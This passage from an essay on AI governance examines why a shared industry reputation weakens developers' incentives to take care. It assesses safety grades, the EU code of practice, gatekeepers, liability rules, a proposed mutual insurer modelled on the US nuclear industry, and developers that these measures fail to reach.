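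Buyers also have to see the grade when they choose. Restaurants in Los Angeles post their hygiene grades in the window, while someone choosing a model has to look for the index. A marketplace such as OpenRouter could show a safety grade next to each model's price. Nobody seems to have measured whether the existing AI safety grades affect sales.

### Codes that somebody enforces

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the EU's code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. xAI signed only that chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are not on the list. Meta called the code too restrictive, according to TechInformed.

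Companies that sign the EU code of practice could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). That should reduce free-riding, because companies that stay out don't get these advantages. Under the chemical industry's code, by contrast, firms that stayed out were as well protected from other firms' accidents as members were.

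The code also has a regulator behind it, the AI Office, which can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). However, Uuk describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament warn that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The letter asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Evidence from the chemical industry supports this request, since audits that didn't check emissions had no detectable effect on them.

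The Frontier Model Forum, an association that leading developers founded in 2023, is closer to a traditional industry body. Its members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about flaws that could make models unsafe, attempts to manipulate models or access them without authorisation, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute says it is unclear how they use the agreement, and it found no public evidence that xAI shares such information with other developers.

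A small association of market leaders has some advantages, since each member bears a large part of any damage to the industry's reputation and knows enough to judge the others. But the Forum doesn't appear to have any power to inspect or punish its members.

Competitors who agree to shut another company out of the market might break the law, because they can look like a cartel even if their purpose is safety. Andrew King's Tuck School of Business article *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* calls direct sanctions the most important condition for an effective code, but warns that they may violate competition law. Successful codes therefore rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. Kranton adds that American law mostly leaves the regulation of relations between firms to the government, while Europe has a stronger tradition of industries regulating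 themselves.

Legal suspicion of standards written by competitors is justified. Engelhardt and Maurer show in a model that established suppliers may be able to keep newcomers out by proposing a high standard. If the leading AI developers wrote a code that only they could afford to follow, it could reduce competition in general as well as careless competition. Having an outside body set the standard and decide on penalties makes this less likely, though the leaders can still lobby that body.

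### Hosts, app stores and large customers

A gatekeeper can raise L by cutting a developer off from its customers, even if those customers wouldn't have left by themselves. It can also require the developer to prove its care before there is any failure for the public to notice, as supermarkets do when they buy only from lettuce companies that have passed their audits.

Having more developers helps gatekeepers. A cloud company that refuses one of only two good models will lose customers to its rivals, but if it refuses one of fifty similar models, most customers will pick another from its list. Engelhardt and Maurer also examine when large buyers can force high standards on their suppliers. A large bank or government department could do this by refusing to buy from any AI developer that fails an independent test.

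The number of gatekeepers matters much more. If a careless developer applies to 20 hosts and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing it, there is still an 88% chance that at least one accepts. With two app stores, the chance is 19%. British advertising regulators rely on a fairly small number of media owners, but dozens of companies host open-weight models.

App stores therefore have more leverage than hosts, but they don't always use it. Millions of people were still downloading Grok's app months after the scandal over sexualised images, so the main app stores evidently still carried it. The delay to xAI's federal agreement was also short. Neither case suggests that gatekeepers will reliably impose a lasting penalty.

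Google, Microsoft and Amazon have conflicting interests because they rent computers to other developers and also make models themselves. They might apply a safety rule more strictly to a rival than to their own products, or overlook problems at a developer they have invested in.

A gatekeeper needs some further reason, such as a law or bad publicity about the models it carries, to protect strangers as well as its own users. A government could require hosts to check that a model has passed certain tests before they offer it. Hosts would then need an agreed list of tests, and there is little sign that they have one.

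### Minimum standards and the courts

In Fleckinger's model of a shared reputation, quality falls as firms enter until it reaches the legal minimum. A higher minimum therefore limits how far crowding can lower quality. The minimum doesn't depend on anyone tracing a failure to a particular firm, but an inspector has to be able to check whether a product meets it. A rule requiring developers to test for dangerous abilities before release is easier to enforce than one requiring them to be safe, although a developer can comply with poor tests.

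Liability makes a company pay compensation after a failure it is responsible for. This covers a weakness in reputational pressure, which relies on customers leaving. Someone shown in a fake intimate image may not be a customer, but may still be able to sue.

Liability can also make up for a shared reputation that spreads the loss too thinly. In the earlier example, where a precaution costs 3, cuts the chance of an incident by 0.1 and N firms share a loss of 100, a firm now takes care if

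0.1 × (compensation + 100/N) ≥ 3

so compensation has to be at least 30 − 100/N. That is 5 with four firms, 20 with ten and 28 with fifty. It never has to exceed 30, because at that level compensation alone justifies the precaution. But if courts can identify the firm responsible in only a quarter of incidents, the necessary amounts are four times as high.

Baniak and Grajzl's model, in which every firm suffers the full shared loss, requires less. With the numbers used earlier, firms stayed careless until thirteen of them were taking care. If each firm also had to pay compensation of 5 per accident, the threshold would fall to seven. With compensation of 10, every firm would take care.

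Ganuza, Gomez and Robles (2013), in *Product Liability versus Reputation*, asked whether firms that fear losing customers also need the threat of legal liability to keep them careful. In their model, customers can't see how careful a firm is, so they boycott it for a time after any accident. The threat of a boycott keeps firms careful, but careful firms sometimes have accidents too, and the boycott then prevents trade that would have benefited both sides. If careless firms also have to pay compensation, a shorter boycott is enough to keep firms careful.

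Suppose care costs a firm 7 per period and an accident does harm worth 4. A careful firm has an accident 10% of the time and a careless one always does. Profit in the next period is worth 90% as much as profit today. By Ganuza and colleagues' formulas, the boycott has to last this long:

| Legal rule | Boycott needed at a price of 10 | Boycott needed at a price of 8.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | 5 periods | No boycott is long enough |
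| Firm pays after every accident (strict liability) | 3 periods | 10 periods |
| Firm pays only if it was careless (negligence) | 2 periods | 5 periods |

In the right-hand column, competition has pushed the price down to 8.5. The firm then has too little future profit to lose for customers alone to keep it careful, but customers and liability together can. In this model, liability therefore does the most good when competition has weakened reputation.

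Ganuza and colleagues find that negligence works better than strict liability because it doesn't hold careful firms liable. This advantage depends on courts being able to tell which firms were careful, and it shrinks as courts make more mistakes. Judges will find it difficult to assess care in AI, where accepted practice changes every few months.

Court cases can also help customers tell which firms are responsible for a harm. If customers learn the verdict, they can boycott those firms and largely spare the others. But companies often settle first, as Character.AI and Google did with the families who sued them, and customers then never learn what a court would have decided.

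A company can't pay more in damages than it has. If a developer worth $10 million has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm, a precaution that removes the risk saves the public $10 million on average but the developer at most $1 million. Small developers often have little money as well as little reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes research by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric which found that companies take even less care when their main worry is going bankrupt through poor sales. Many AI start-ups are probably in that position.

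### "Hostages of each other"

Insurance can turn a possible future penalty into a yearly bill for a company. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators realised that one careless plant could ruin them all. The political scientist Joseph Rees used the phrase "hostages of each other" for this shared risk in the title of his book.

US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, collects good practices and gives each operator a report card. The institute relies mainly on peer pressure, but the industry's insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, adds a financial incentive. The insurer is a mutual, owned by its policyholders. An operator has to belong to the institute to buy a policy, and its inspection results affect its premiums.

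This addresses every part of the formula. Inspectors look for problems before an accident (n), they know which operator runs the plant (a), and a careless operator pays a higher premium (L). An operator's incentive to be careful no longer depends on public attention.

The institute can also rely on a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can revoke an operator's licence. In one case, the institute got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by leaking damaging information to the commission. Without the threat of regulatory action, a stubborn operator could have ignored its peers.

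Cristian Trout, who tells this history in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls the arrangement unusually effective. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from insurance, because the institute, the mutual and tougher regulation all followed the same accident. Before the 1979 accident, nuclear plants already had liability insurance from an ordinary company with investors. That insurer didn't prevent the accident, although it may have prevented others.

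Making companies share the cost of accidents was not enough either. Since 1975, American law has required all nuclear operators to help pay for a major accident at any plant, but only after it happens. Trout points out that the operators did not create an effective institute or a mutual until they had suffered a disaster and begun to pay premiums in advance. Like a shared reputation, a shared bill also puts less pressure on each firm in a crowded industry. If fifty equal firms split the bill, the careless one pays only 2% of it.

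Operators who depend on each other may also help each other hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the plant's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did. AI developers in a similar position might tell each other about a rival's failure but keep it from the public.

### A mutual insurer for AI

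Trout proposes a similar arrangement for AI. Governments would require a few of the most advanced developers to each carry about $2 billion or more in insurance against specific catastrophes, such as an AI system that disables critical infrastructure or helps someone make a biological weapon. Large companies could not use a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would have little reason to challenge the parent.

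Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for 6% to 10% of the insured amount. He expects few to offer any cover above $500 million. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million. Trout would prefer the developers to form a mutual, which would return any surplus to them and could borrow their engineers. If the developers refused, the government could make insurance companies provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

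One insurer covering every leading developer would benefit from all the accidents it prevented. Competing insurers would have less reason to pay for safety research, because their rivals could use the results. Trout therefore argues against requiring many AI companies to buy small, general policies. Insurers could sell those policies cheaply to win customers and wait to see what went wrong.

A shared insurer might also help with a problem that reputational pressure can't solve. Even if every developer meant well, having more developers would make it more likely that one of them misjudges a risk. If each has a 2% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe, the chance that at least one does so is about 10% with five developers and 64% with fifty. Pressure to be careful won't correct a developer that already believes it is being careful, but an insurer could ask for a second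 opinion before covering the release.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which offers insurance for AI. The company didn't fund his research, but its business gives readers a reason to examine his argument closely.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied insurance against cyberattacks, doubt that insurers could tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. Trout accepts that this would be difficult, but says a government agency would have the same problem. Insurers could start with things that are easy to check, such as how widely a company's models are used, and refuse cover to developers without certain protections. Charging by size would discourage reckless expansion, but it wouldn't reward a developer for being more careful than another of the same size. The proposal's effect on care therefore depends mostly on the inspections.

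Insurers could save money by lobbying to weaken the law so that it awards less compensation, but Trout cites a study of American legal reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little sign of their influence. He prefers strict liability to negligence because courts in practice judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. Under a negligence rule, a single insurer could therefore reduce its costs by keeping the whole industry's standards low. Ganuza and colleagues favour negligence because it spares careful companies, but they assume the standard of care is fixed. Trout's concern seems more serious for AI, where a few companies largely determine what counts as normal practice.

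A government that relied on an insurer's inspectors might never develop its own expertise. Trout replies that private and public inspection can support each other, and that insurers have sometimes lobbied for stricter laws, as they did for airbags in cars. The nuclear example fits this reply, but it also shows how much the institute needed a capable regulator.

The Frontier Model Forum would be an obvious starting point for such an institution, though Trout says it is still very far from being one. A legal requirement to insure could also protect developers from competition law when they cooperate on safety. No government appears to have adopted the proposal.

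### Developers the measures don't reach

The developers hardest to pressure are those that publish their weights, those based abroad and those with no reputation to lose. Some belong to all three groups.

| Measure | Open-weight models | Providers abroad | Firms with no name to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | The developer can't see most uses of its model | A regulator may be unable to check their records | The strictest duties cover only advanced models |
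| Safety grades | A renamed copy may lose the original's grade | Testers can grade them without their consent | Few buyers will look up their grade |
| Codes | An association can't recall published weights | The big Chinese developers haven't signed the EU's code | They gain little by joining |
| Gatekeepers | Users can switch hosts or run the model themselves | They may find a host or app store at home | Hosts can refuse them at little cost, but first have to check them |
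| Liability | Victims may be unable to prove which version caused the harm | Victims may have to sue in another country | The firm may go bankrupt first |
| Mutual insurance | Cover bought before release can't control later changes | A national law may not reach them | Trout's proposal leaves them out |

Measures for open-weight models have to work mainly before release. For example, a minimum standard could require developers to remove cyberattack material from training data, as Moonshot did. The same standard could apply to companies that retrain a published model and sell access to it, since they can reintroduce harms that the original developer prevented.

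DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu must report unlawful content to the Chinese authorities, but those rules focus on controlling information. If a model attacks a European hospital's systems, the hospital may never see the reports. The EU has more influence over a foreign developer that wants European customers than over one that only posts its weights online.

Small firms are easiest to reach through the companies they depend on. A company that hosts models could run a standard set of tests on every new model, keep a record of which version it ran and refuse developers that won't identify themselves. This would cover thousands of deployers without any of them having to inspect a model. It would not stop a scammer who runs downloaded weights on a home computer.
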